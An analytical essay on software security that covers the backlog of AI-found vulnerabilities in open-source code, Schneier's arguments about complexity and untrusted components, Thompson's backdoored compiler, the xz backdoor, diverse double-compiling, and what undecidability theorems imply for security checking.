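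Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software shows how large the backlog has become. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 1,596 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 97. The record listed 26,153 findings and 202 fixes by September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and 37,966 findings and 217 fixes by 2 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

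The record probably understates the fixes. Anthropic updates it only occasionally, and VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the record lists as fixed. Many of the findings have also not reached a maintainer yet. Even so, Anthropic's systems added nearly 12,000 findings in two months, while the number of recorded fixes rose by 15.

VulnCheck also points out that attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if flaws were being fixed before attackers could use them, which was the aim.

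Some reports waste maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. Mozilla could fix 271 flaws quickly because it has paid engineers who know the code, but volunteers may maintain a small library in their spare time.

Owners then have to install the fixes, and a hurried fix can stop a system working. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, systems failed at Microsoft, the American aviation authority, the bank Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. All of them said that hacking was not the cause, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. CNA (2026) quoted security experts and officials who thought hurried patches were probably a major factor. One expert said that emergency patches often go into core systems within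 hours, without full testing.

There is little evidence that the outages had a common cause. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a software defect combined with a surge in traffic and reduced capacity, and that the Transportation Department blamed a router that a contractor had installed. Only the NSA's outage has been officially attributed to a patch, by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. But he also told a congressional committee that nothing so far indicated a connection between the outages, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance found no public proof that patches for AI-found flaws had caused all of the outages.

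Whatever caused these outages, owners face a trade-off. Installing a patch untested can take a bank offline, which harms security because availability is part of it. Testing the patch first leaves the flaw open for longer. Organisations take an average of 243 days to patch, according to Healey, while VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

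### What running out of flaws would look like

The clearest sign that defenders are depleting the supply of flaws would be finding fewer new ones in code that somebody has already searched. For example, if Mozilla repeatedly searched the same version of Firefox with the same model and the same amount of computing, each search should find fewer new flaws. A later, better model should then find only a few more. Industry totals can't show this, because searchers keep moving on to code that nobody has examined before. Microsoft fixed fewer flaws in November than in October, but one month's drop could have many causes.

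Nobody seems to have published a series of repeated searches for flaws that holds the code and the effort constant. The existing evidence is mixed.

Firefox and Java both provide evidence against the idea that flaws will run out early. In Firefox, the second Claude model found ten times as many flaws as the first, although a larger effort may partly explain the difference. In November two researchers at Calif used AI to find a flaw in Java that could let a stranger run code on some machines without logging in. Calif says that finding the flaw took an hour, that a working exploit took two more, and that the AI cost less than $200. Java is old and very widely used, and Oracle, which maintains it, had already released thousands of security fixes across its products that year. If serious flaws in Java were sparse, finding another would probably have taken more time and money, though a single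 find may owe a lot to luck.

The curl results are more encouraging. Outsiders had been searching curl for flaws to earn rewards until the project closed its bug bounty in January, and none of the 25 reports that the maintainers assessed described a serious flaw. We would expect this of well-searched code, but it is one project and a small sample.

Duplicates in Anthropic's record rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck says this is because other people found and fixed the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. If so, different searchers are starting to find the same flaws, as one would also expect if flaws were running out. But duplicates are only about 4 per cent of the findings, and the jump may partly reflect when Anthropic updated the record.

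### Whether defence wins in the long run

In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin argues that AI will eventually favour the defence. He also uses "sparse" and "dense", but to describe how much of the code people search rather than how many flaws it contains. Until now, he says, attackers and defenders have each examined small and mostly different parts of a huge amount of software. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders haven't also found, so when the two searches barely overlap, attackers can use most of what they find. AI makes it possible to search nearly everything. If defenders find all the flaws, attackers have no zero-days left, even if they have the same model.

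Defenders may even benefit if attackers use the same model, because both sides would then tend to find the same flaws. In Anderson's example, the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug could rise from 1 per cent to well over half, without Brian finding every bug in the program.

Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier methods, has found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. He reasons that many vulnerabilities are easy to spot for anyone who reads the right lines, and that nobody had read most of this code with security in mind. He expects exceptions, such as use-after-free bugs, flaws that depend on exact timing, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. Developers will also be able to search new code before release, which would reduce the number of flaws they add.

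This is the best case for the defenders, but it depends heavily on the guess of 70 to 80 per cent. The first Claude model to search Firefox found about 27 flaws. Someone who made the same guess then, at 75 per cent, would have expected about nine more, but the next model found 271. The first search may have been much less thorough, but an observer at the time would have had trouble telling a shallow search from a nearly complete one. Schneier also expects the defence to have the advantage eventually, but he lists how plentiful vulnerabilities are, and whether AI can find the subtle ones, as open questions.

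New code could also undo some of the gains. Schneier wrote in spring 2026 that AI-written software was generally full of vulnerabilities, though he expected it to improve. If programmers with AI tools write twice as much code of the same quality, the product that settled at 500 vulnerabilities will settle at 1,000.

Chauvin himself expects a difficult time in 2026 and 2027. Attackers can learn from every patch where the flaw was, and AI can turn that information into an exploit before most owners have installed the patch. He calculates that there were about 17 times as many critical vulnerabilities in 2025 as flaws that CISA added to its list of exploited flaws, and thinks this was mostly because attackers lacked the time to use the rest. He expects the gap to disappear as AI takes over the work. VulnCheck's stable figure of 1.4 per cent suggests that this had not happened by mid-November,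 although the figure covers vulnerabilities of every severity.

Healey thinks fixing flaws will always be harder than finding them, because people have to check that a fix does not break anything and persuade whole organisations to adopt it. He accepts that software might eventually be cleared of its old flaws, but he expects years of damage first. He thinks that until then, AI-driven defence will mainly benefit rich, well-run organisations and the customers of large technology companies. Factory equipment, hospital devices and home routers often lack that protection.

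Some of these devices will never receive a fix. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigerators. One of the flaws lets a stranger take over the device with a single request. VulnCheck's sensors recorded the first attempted attack an hour and forty minutes after the flaws appeared in the American vulnerability database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches for the controller in March, so supermarkets can protect themselves only by taking it off the open internet or replacing it.

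## Schneier's case: complexity and components nobody can check

Schneier has argued since the 1990s that products like the supermarket controller are the normal result of how people build computers. He says that complex systems contain more flaws than anyone can find, and that their owners depend on components they can't check. The two claims need different evidence because the first is about mistakes and the second is largely about sabotage.

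### The 1999 argument

*Why Computers Are Insecure* (1999) begins by comparing security engineering with safety engineering. A safety engineer designs a product to survive random faults, while a security engineer has to make it survive an opponent who causes faults at the worst moment and in the worst way. Schneier calls designing against such an opponent "programming Satan's computer", a phrase he borrows from Ross Anderson.

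Programmers usually write a small piece of software, test it, fix it and test it again. This works for features, because a tester can see whether a feature works. Schneier's counterexample is an encrypted phone, whose owner can make and receive calls, try and fail to eavesdrop on them, and still have no idea whether the phone is secure. *A Plea for Simplicity* (1999), published the same month, concludes that no amount of beta testing, in which customers try out an early version, can ever uncover a security flaw.

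That is too strong, since fuzzing is a kind of testing and finds vulnerabilities all the time. But Schneier's argument only needs the weaker claim that passing tests doesn't show a product to be secure. The full argument then goes like this:

1. Testing cannot show that a system is secure, so somebody has to analyse it.
2. Analysis gets harder as a system gains options, functions, interfaces and interactions.
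3. A more complex system also has more flaws to begin with.
4. So systems become less secure as they become more complex.

Schneier uses "analysis" to mean a review of the specification, the design, the source code and the way people run the system. He says this is slow and expensive, almost nobody did it, and a review of version 1.0 reveals little about version 1.1. In the later Cloudbleed bug, for example, the faulty code did no harm until the code around it changed. Schneier also concedes that even a thorough review can't show that a product is secure.

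Interactions matter because they make security necessary in software that didn't need it before. People had long known that programs like sendmail had to withstand attack. Word and Excel had to as well once viruses began to spread inside documents.

### Counting the interactions

Schneier (2000) quantified the second step in his March newsletter. A system with *n* settings, each with two choices, has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of settings that might interact badly and 2ⁿ possible configurations.

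| Settings | Pairs of settings | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | about 1 million |
| 30 | 435 | about 1 billion |

A reviewer could work through 435 pairs, even though each pair can be set in four ways, but nobody can review a billion configurations one by one.

The same formula applies to the parts of a program. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs. Suppose each part has a 99.9 per cent chance of being free of vulnerabilities, independently of the others. The chance that all 1,000 are free of them is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. Now suppose that every part is free of vulnerabilities on its own, but one pair in 100,000 interacts in a way an attacker can use. The system would have about five such pairs on average, and the chance that it has none is about 0.7 per cent.

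Schneier adds that a system is only as secure as its weakest link, so a single bad pair may be enough to make the whole system insecure. His main example of growing complexity was Windows. Windows 3.1 had 3 million lines of code in 1992, while estimates for Windows 2000 ranged from 35 to 60 million. If the number of flaws per line stayed constant, Windows 2000 would have 12 to 20 times as many flaws.

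In the preface to *Secrets and Lies* (2000), Schneier goes further and argues that modern systems have so many components and connections, some of them unknown even to their designers, that "insecurities always remain". That would mean no complex system is secure, which the arithmetic doesn't establish. If only one pair in 10 million interacts badly, the system with 1,000 parts has a 95 per cent chance of containing no bad pair. The result depends as much on the error rate as on the number of parts, and Schneier offers no measurement of that rate. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. If they cluster in a few badly written parts, the chance that a system has none is higher than calculated.

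An obvious objection to Schneier is that simple systems fail too. In *The Complexity Trap*, Ferguson and Schneier answer that simple failures are simple to avoid and happen because people can't or won't apply what they know, whereas nobody really knows how to handle complexity. The history of `gets` supports their claim about simple failures.

### Why simple machines cost more

In his early essays, Schneier blames complexity on the demand for features. Dullien gave a better explanation in a 2018 talk, which the computer scientist Andrew Appel summarises in Princeton CITP's *The anomaly of cheap complexity*. For most of history, a complicated device cost more to build than a simple one. With computers, it is often cheaper to buy a very complicated device and make it imitate a simple one.

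One reason is that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Another is that factories make the same processors in such huge numbers that some cost pennies. A simple chip designed for one job might be much easier to secure, but its buyer would have to pay the full cost of designing it. Similarly, an enormous operating system is free, while a small one made to order is very expensive.

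Schneier endorsed this account in an August 2022 blog post (*Entries Tagged "complexity"*) and applied it to refrigerators. Twenty years earlier, a manufacturer would have designed a controller specifically for the refrigerator. Now it buys a standard chip that comes with internet software, Bluetooth, a microphone and a video port, and engineers use these features because the chip already includes them.

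Dullien's talk also connected cheap complexity with the weird machine. According to CyberSecPolitics' *Security, Moore's Law, and Cheap Complexity* (2018), he described software as a way to make a complex processor behave like a simpler machine, and exploits as a way to unlock that complexity again. For example, a refrigerator's controller only has to keep the food cold, but an attacker who takes it over can use it as a networked computer.

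Dullien thought that defenders had become significantly better over the previous fifteen years, but that complexity had grown even faster. Schneier had said much the same in *Security Is a State of Mind*, a Dr. Dobb's magazine interview from about 2008. Appel reports that Dullien gave society a 10 per cent chance of getting this right.

### Parts from strangers

Dullien counts about 40 processors in an average laptop, each running its own firmware, and the laptop's owner can't really be sure what any of it does. Schneier wrote about this problem in a September 2019 essay, *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, prompted by the American government's dispute with Huawei, a Chinese company that makes equipment for 5G mobile networks. China could order Huawei to build back doors, or hidden means of access, into routers that other countries depend on.

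Schneier argues that excluding one company would leave most of the problem in place. Engineers from more than a hundred countries design and program phones and computers, and thousands of them could each slip a back door into a product alone. A *supply-chain attack* reaches its victim through a component, tool or update supplied by someone else. For example, the NotPetya worm spread through a fraudulent update to a popular Ukrainian accounting package, and the NSA tampered with Cisco routers on their way to Syria's telephone company. A factory can also add a back door to a chip whose design is sound.

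Schneier concludes that people have no choice but to trust computers completely, but cannot verify that computers deserve it. He compares inspecting them to looking for a needle in a haystack without knowing what a needle looks like. A back door can take almost any form, unlike a call to `gets`, which an inspector can search for because it always looks the same. *Bases for Trust in a Supply Chain* (Schneider and Sherman, 2021) points out that an attacker can disguise a back door as an ordinary mistake.

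Microsoft has let governments read the source code of Windows since 2003, and Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, in 2010 where British experts could examine its products. But inspectors may see a different copy from the one customers receive. Schneier thinks such openness helps but is far from enough.

Inspection sometimes works. Schneier mentions a back door in Linux that people found in 2003 by reading the source code. "Impossible to verify" is therefore best read as impossible to verify completely. Even on that reading, the argument supports only the claim that nobody can *know* a system is secure.

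The other remedy is to build a system that stays secure even if some of its parts are hostile. Schneier thinks nobody yet knows how to do this, since nobody really knows how to build a secure system even from secure parts. The shop could have a web server that correctly sends out any file in the public folder, and a backup program that correctly copies important files, including the password file, to whatever folder the administrator chooses. If she chooses the public folder, anyone on the internet can download the password file, even though both programs did what their makers intended.

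### Why spare copies don't stop an attacker

Engineers know how to build reliable systems out of unreliable parts. Schneier's example is the internet, which keeps working when individual machines fail. The method depends on failures being mostly unrelated.

Suppose the shop runs three servers and accepts an answer only if at least two agree. If each server gives a wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, at random, two or more are wrong together only about 0.03 per cent of the time. This makes wrong answers more than thirty times rarer without improving any of the servers.

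An attacker's successes aren't random in this way. If all three servers run the same program, a request that takes over one takes over the others, so the extra copies add no protection. The shop could buy three different programs instead. Schneider and Sherman likewise say that copies help only if they are independent and have different vulnerabilities. Even then, the benefit depends on how hard each program is to break. The table assumes that the attacker's chances against the three programs are independent.

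| Chance of breaking into any one server | Chance of controlling the vote (two of three) | Chance of reading the password file (any one) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |

A majority vote among three mediocre servers is no harder to corrupt than a single mediocre server. The last column is worse because every server needs the password file to check logins, so an attacker who wants to read it only has to break into the weakest one. Copies can protect integrity, but they make confidentiality harder to protect. The shop also has to trust the device that counts the votes.

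### Thompson's compiler

Reading a program's source code doesn't reveal what the program does if the compiler secretly adds code of its own. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed this in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his speech accepting the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

The trick relies on programmers writing a C compiler in C and compiling each version with the previous one. Thompson's harmless example is the symbol `\v`, which stands for a vertical tab, character number 11. An old compiler can't translate the symbol, so a programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source code and compiles it. The new compiler can translate `\v`, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. From then on, the number appears nowhere in the source, but each compiler still builds it into the next.

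A back door can travel the same way. Thompson added two pieces of code to the compiler:

- When the compiler recognises the source of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, it adds code that also accepts a password known to Thompson.
- When the compiler recognises its own source, it adds both pieces of code to the new compiler.

The second piece has to reproduce itself, which is possible because a program can contain a description of its own text and print it. Thompson compiled this source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and removed both pieces from the source. Anyone could then read every line of `login` and the compiler and find nothing wrong. If they recompiled everything from that clean source, the installed compiler would insert the back door again.

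Thompson concluded that you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself. He added that he could have hidden the back door in any program that handles other programs, or even in a processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect. He credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics that he could no longer identify. The critique was Karger and Schell's 1974 evaluation, which *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* cites.

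Thompson actually built the backdoored compiler. Russ Cox, a programmer, obtained the code from him and published it with explanations in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). According to thaliaarchi's *Trusting Trust*, a colleague in another department noticed that the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself, because Thompson had made a small mistake in handling a piece of text. The colleague rebuilt the compiler from a lower-level language and unintentionally removed the backdoor.

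### Compiling twice

David A. Wheeler found a defence, *diverse double-compiling*, which uses a second compiler to check the first. Schneier (2006) introduced Wheeler's paper in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, writing that for two decades everyone had believed there was no defence.

Suppose the shop's supplier has a compiler it suspects, together with that compiler's source code, and another compiler from somewhere else. In the simplest case, the check has three steps:

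1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the other compiler. The result should behave as the source describes, although its machine code will look different, because a different compiler produced it.
2. Use that result to compile the same source again. The output should now be exactly what an honest version of the suspect compiler would produce from its own source.
3. Compare this output, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

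If they match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source. They don't match if the suspect compiler contains Thompson's additions, because the clean source never passed through a compiler that would put the additions back. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives a formal proof and tries the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and GCC, which is large and widely used in industry.

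The method needs a second compiler that doesn't contain the same back door. It may have other bugs or even other back doors, as long as they don't affect this job. On a mailing list in 2023, another developer objected that somebody must first prove that one of the compilers is trustworthy or that the two share no compromise. Wheeler (2023), in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, replied that his dissertation explains how to get a trusted compiler, or compilers that are *unlikely* to share a compromise.

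This check uses diversity better than the vote among three servers does. A tester who repeats it with several compilers needs only one of them to be uncorrupted, since a single mismatch reveals the attack. To avoid detection, an attacker would need to have already corrupted all of them in compatible ways, including any the tester might choose later.

Other assumptions are harder to avoid. The compilers must produce identical output from identical input, so the comparison would fail if a compiler wrote the time into each file. The machine that does the comparing must report the result correctly. And a match shows only that the program corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source. Cox, quoted in Tanglao (2023), remarks that approximately nobody checks whether the Linux programs people download match the published code.

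### Half a second

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that failed logins on a test machine were using too much processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. This was interfering with his measurements of a database's speed, so he looked for the cause. He traced the problem to xz, a free compression program, and on 29 March he announced on a public mailing list that xz contained a back door.

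Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful improvements to xz and gradually taking over its maintenance from a tired volunteer. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with machine code hidden in files supposedly meant for testing decompression. The instruction that started the attack was in the packaged release but not in the public source code repository, where other programmers would normally look. Schneier had warned in 2019 that what people examine may differ from what they receive.

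The target was OpenSSH, which doesn't use xz. Several versions of Linux had modified OpenSSH to report its status to another component, and that component loaded xz's library. The holder of a secret key could then have run commands on those machines without logging in. Few people would have expected the security of their logins to depend on a compression program, so this is good evidence for Schneier's point that systems contain connections their designers don't know about.

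When Freund found the back door, it had reached mostly test versions of Linux. He was able to trace it because the code was open, but he was also lucky. Freund noticed an extra half-second and Thompson's colleague an extra byte, and a more careful attacker would have avoided both symptoms. Nobody can estimate from these two discoveries how many back doors have no symptoms.

Wheeler's check would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because the compiler had not been tampered with. Comparing the packaged release with the public source could have revealed the extra instruction, but a reader would still have had to recognise it as an attack.

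Some supply-chain attacks don't take years. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main public library of JavaScript components. When a developer installed an infected component, the worm searched their computer for passwords and access keys, and used any npm keys it found to publish infected versions of the components that developer maintained. A developer who had checked every line of their own code could still have passed it on. CISA counted more than 500 compromised components. Researchers noticed the worm quickly, partly because it posted the stolen secrets in public.

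### Keeping complexity behind a wall

The arithmetic of pairs applies only if any part can interact with any other. Designers can prevent most of these interactions by dividing a system into modules that communicate only through narrow interfaces. Bellovin (2020), a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that the difficulty of understanding a program grows in theory with the square of its length, and that modules are meant to limit this growth.

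Suppose the 1,000 parts are divided into 20 modules of 50, and only one part of each module can communicate with other modules. Each module contains 1,225 pairs of parts, which makes 24,500 across all the modules, and the 20 communicating parts form another 190 pairs. The total is 24,690, about a twentieth of the 499,500 pairs that could interact without modules. If one pair in 100,000 interacts badly, using modules raises the chance that the system has no bad pair from 0.7 to 78 per cent.

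Schneier wrote in his newsletter in 2000 that modularity works against security, because security often fails where two modules meet. This is compatible with Bellovin's point, since modules remove many possible interactions, and those that remain deserve most of the reviewers' attention. Bellovin also warns in *Managing Complexity* that separating complicated functions from the parts that protect security sometimes makes the interfaces complicated.

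The separation also has to be enforced. In an ordinary C program, modules are mostly a way of organising the text, and an overflow in one can change the memory of another. Schneider and Sherman give the example of a *hypervisor*, a potentially small program that runs several complete operating systems on one computer and keeps their memory apart. If the shop runs its web server on one operating system and its accounts on another, an intruder who controls the first must still get past the hypervisor to read the accounts. The security of the accounts then depends on far less code, but it still depends on the processor.

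This objection shows that Schneier overstated his case when he later wrote, in the paperback introduction to *Secrets and Lies*, that systems "necessarily" become less secure as they become more complex. Android's memory-safety flaws, for example, fell steeply while Google kept adding code. All else being equal, more complexity probably does mean less security. But the choice of language and how well modules are isolated from each other can outweigh a great deal of extra code. Cheap complexity is then one reason designers often don't isolate modules.

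### Parts that need no trust

The claim that people must trust their components completely is also too broad. When a customer's browser encrypts a password before sending it to a shop, a hostile router along the way can delay or block the message, but it can't read the password or change the message unnoticed. This assumes that the encryption works and that the customer's computer and the shop's server are secure.

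That doesn't resolve Schneier's worry about 5G. He was less concerned about eavesdropping than about a foreign government turning off the power or making cars crash, and a router that merely stops working can seriously disrupt a power station that needs the network. But a second network from another supplier may solve this availability problem. Spare copies work much better for availability, because a message has to get through only one of the networks.

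People can also use a machine they don't trust if they have an independent way to check its results. Appel gives the example of voting. Any of the layers inside a vote-counting computer, from the election software down to the processor's microcode, could be corrupt, and no technical mechanism can rule this out. Yet election-security experts recommend using such computers to count paper ballots, as long as officials then check a suitable sample of the ballots by hand. This audit should catch any miscount large enough to change the winner.

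Not every job allows such a check. People can compare a count with the ballots, but they have no paper record that would show whether a server has secretly copied its password file to a stranger. Some part of the system must also handle the passwords unencrypted, and Dullien's point that nobody can write secure programs for untrustworthy hardware applies to that part. Designers can avoid having to trust most of the supply chain, but they will always have to trust some components.

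### How Schneier's view has changed

In 1999 Schneier didn't believe that computer security would ever get better. He thought people could either knowingly accept ever more features and ever less security, or slow down and simplify, but he didn't expect customers to demand simplicity. His short-term advice to companies was to hire outside specialists. He was then chief technology officer of Counterpane, which sold that service, but he remained pessimistic after he left the job.

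*Secrets and Lies* argued that since prevention always fails somewhere, defenders should also detect attacks and respond to them, making security a continuing process. By 2019, Schneier had also called for new technology, possibly based on AI, that could inspect systems faster and more thoroughly than people can. But in 2022 he still said that complexity makes attack easier and defence harder.

In April 2026, Schneier took what he called an optimistic view in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. He still described code without vulnerabilities as "an impossible goal", but he could imagine AI tools finding and fixing flaws as a normal part of writing software, until no easily found flaws remained. If the technology became really good, he added, code could become "essentially vulnerability-free". Later that month, in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*,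 he and Barath Raghavan asked whether such tools would favour attack or defence and answered, "The defense eventually, probably".

This optimism is consistent with most of his 1999 argument, which was that systems were insecure because only analysis could find their flaws and almost nobody would pay for it. A machine that analyses code cheaply changes only the cost. His optimism also depends on AI tools learning to write sound fixes as well as find flaws, and on owners installing the fixes quickly. Schneier and Raghavan expect phones, browsers and large internet services to do best. They want equipment that nobody can patch to sit behind restrictive, constantly updated firewalls, and they think there may be a few years of constant hacking before security improves.

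Schneier also expects more "instant software", which an AI writes for one user and may delete after use. Attackers usually have no copy of such a program to study, and an exploit for one would rarely work on another. But these programs would still run on the same few operating systems and processors as other software, so they would do little to reduce the risk from flaws in those components.

Schneier's argument about components has changed least. AI may make inspection faster, but an inspector still has to know that the version inspected is the version in use. The inspection tools are also components. Schneier expects attackers to try to corrupt them, doubts whether anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, and writes that there might always be a "trusting trust problem". If the shop let an AI model rewrite its server every night, the model would become part of the shop's trusted computing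 base.

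## What undecidability theorems do and do not rule out

No inspection tool, with or without AI, can correctly decide for every program whether it is secure. "Security is unsolvable" can mean four things, and this is the only one with a mathematical proof. The proof doesn't establish the other three, though some writers take it to mean that security is hopeless.

### The halting problem

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that some questions about computation are *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure answers them correctly in every case. The best known is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will stop or run forever.

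Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* why the obvious methods of deciding whether a program will stop don't work. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops. A checker that gives up after a million steps will be wrong about a program that stops one step later. A program that returns to exactly the same state will loop forever, but some programs run forever without repeating a state because they keep writing to new memory.

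The proof applies to any checker, however it works. Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a program eventually stops. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text and does the opposite of the checker's answer, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

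### From stopping to leaking a file

Now suppose a company sells a checker that can always tell whether a program will ever send out the shop's password file. A customer who wants to know whether some program P stops could write a new program with two steps:

1. Run P on dummy copies of the shop's files, with no network connection.
2. If P finishes, send out the password file.

The new program leaks the password file if and only if P stops. The company's checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist either. The dummy files and the missing connection are necessary because otherwise P itself might leak the password file and then run forever. Evans uses a similar precaution in a proof about viruses.

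In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial property of programs' behaviour is undecidable, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others don't. This result, now known as Rice's theorem, does not cover properties of a program's text. A tool can easily check whether source code contains a call to `gets`, but no tool can determine for every program whether that call will ever run.

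It is easier to confirm that a program leaks the file than to confirm that it never does. A tester with unlimited time could try more and more inputs, running the program for longer and longer on each, and would eventually see a leak if there was one, but would never finish if there wasn't.

### Cohen's virus

Fred Cohen, who gave the first formal account of computer viruses, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by copying itself into them, possibly in altered form. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984), he imagines a perfect virus detector and a program that runs the detector on itself. The program infects other files only if the detector does not flag it as a virus, so the detector is always wrong about it. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar results, including one about malicious programs that activate only when triggered.

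Cohen also wrote that every virus has a scheme that can detect it, and that every scheme has a virus that can get around it. In his example, a defender recognises a virus by its first line, 1234567, and the attacker changes that line to 123456. The first claim needs a qualification for viruses that rewrite themselves, because some can take so many forms that no detector could catch every form without also raising false alarms. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) lists the existence of such undetectable viruses alongside Cohen's theorem.

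### Who chooses the program

These theorems rule out a single method that correctly decides, for every program, whether it is secure, but they don't rule out a proof that a particular program is secure. For any one program, either a checker that always prints "secure" or one that always prints "insecure" is right, and finding out which is the hard part.

A proof may not exist. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that, whatever consistent axioms mathematicians choose, some programs run forever but nobody can prove from those axioms that they do. But the shop's supplier doesn't have to deal with arbitrary programs. It can write the server and the proof together, and rewrite any part it can't prove.

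An antivirus company has to judge programs that attackers can write to fool its detector. A browser runs programs from strangers, but it doesn't have to predict what they will do because it can refuse them access to the user's files. Evans sees no theoretical reason why defences that restrict behaviour couldn't be perfect, although it is hard to define harmful behaviour without also blocking useful programs.

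A tool can also handle every program if it is allowed to make one kind of mistake. Outside `unsafe` blocks, Rust's compiler rejects any code it can't show to be memory-safe, including some harmless code. A fuzzer makes the opposite mistake and misses some real flaws. Böhme lists the theorems of Gödel, Rice and Cohen among the fundamental limits on security analysis, but says such limits "have never stopped us from making progress". He also warns that a cautious tool may raise so many false alarms that a developer overlooks the real flaw.

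The halting problem is undecidable only for machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so someone could run a program until it either stopped or repeated a state. This is impractical because even 16 kilobytes of memory have 2 to the power 131,072 possible states, a number with 39,457 digits.

### A filter that somebody can check completely

Suppose the shop's server passes every requested page name through a small filter. The filter accepts only names made of letters, then one dot, then more letters, as in `shoes.html`. It reads one character at a time and stores only which of five states it is in.

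| Current state | Next character is a letter | Next character is a dot | Next character is anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Name | Reject | Reject |
| Name | Name | Dot | Reject |
| Dot | Ending | Reject | Reject |
| Ending | Ending | Reject | Reject |
| Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The filter accepts a name if it is in the state "Ending" when the name ends. To leave the public folder, a request needs either a slash or the name `..`. A slash counts as "anything else", which always leads to "Reject", and the filter never leaves that state. A dot at the start of a name also leads to "Reject", so the request `../../etc/passwd` fails at its first character.

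These fifteen entries settle the question for infinitely many names, covering every length. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the filter is far less powerful than a general program. It reads each character once and then stops, so it can't run forever.

The proof covers only the filter, which would still let through a request for a password file misplaced in the public folder as `passwords.txt`.

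### Input languages kept simple on purpose

Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus proposed using this kind of restriction much more widely. *The Science of Insecurity* (2011) argues that a huge share of insecurity comes from message formats that nobody can process securely without solving an unsolvable problem. Their approach, *language-theoretic security* or LangSec, treats the acceptable inputs to a program as a language with a precise grammar.

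LangSec has two main rules. The input language should be simple enough for a program to decide whether any input belongs to it, and the program should check the whole input before other code acts on it. Bratus and Patterson (2012), in *Shotgun parsers in the cross-hairs*, criticise the common practice of scattering the checks through the code that acts on the input.

Computer scientists rank languages by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. The five-state filter can recognise page names, but no machine with a fixed number of states can check that brackets match when they can be nested to any depth, because it would have to remember how many are open. A machine with a stack can do this, and the languages it recognises are called *deterministic context-free languages*. LangSec recommends designing input formats that are no more complex than these.

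Simple languages also make it easier to check that two programs interpret a message in the same way. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) describes attacks that exploit differences in interpretation. For example, a filter that looks only for literal dots would accept `%2e%2e`, which a web server may later convert into two dots. A procedure can always decide whether two deterministic context-free grammars describe the same language, but no procedure can do so for all context-free grammars.

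Cohen (1984) noted that systems without general-purpose computing could be protected from viruses, but he didn't think this option was of practical interest. LangSec is more practical because it limits only the messages a computer accepts and leaves the computer as powerful as before. But it can't do much for a browser's JavaScript engine, whose input is itself a program. A correctly formatted request can also be illegitimate, as when a customer requests somebody else's order.

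### Spring's argument that flaws never run out

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, goes much further than LangSec. He concludes that, with today's computers, nobody can produce useful software without vulnerabilities.

Spring defines vulnerable states as those that violate the owner's security policy, then imagines a function that labels every state of every program as secure or vulnerable. Computing it would require determining which states each program reaches, and therefore whether the program ever stops, so no general method exists. He accepts that such a function is possible for a particular program that someone has seen stop.

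Spring applies the result to real computers by calculating that a program using 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10 to the power 8.4 billion possible states. Even if a proof tool could summarize each kilobyte in a single statement, about 10 to the power 1 million combinations would remain. Cryptographers consider 10⁷⁷ possibilities too many to search, so Spring says we must assume that undiscovered vulnerabilities remain.

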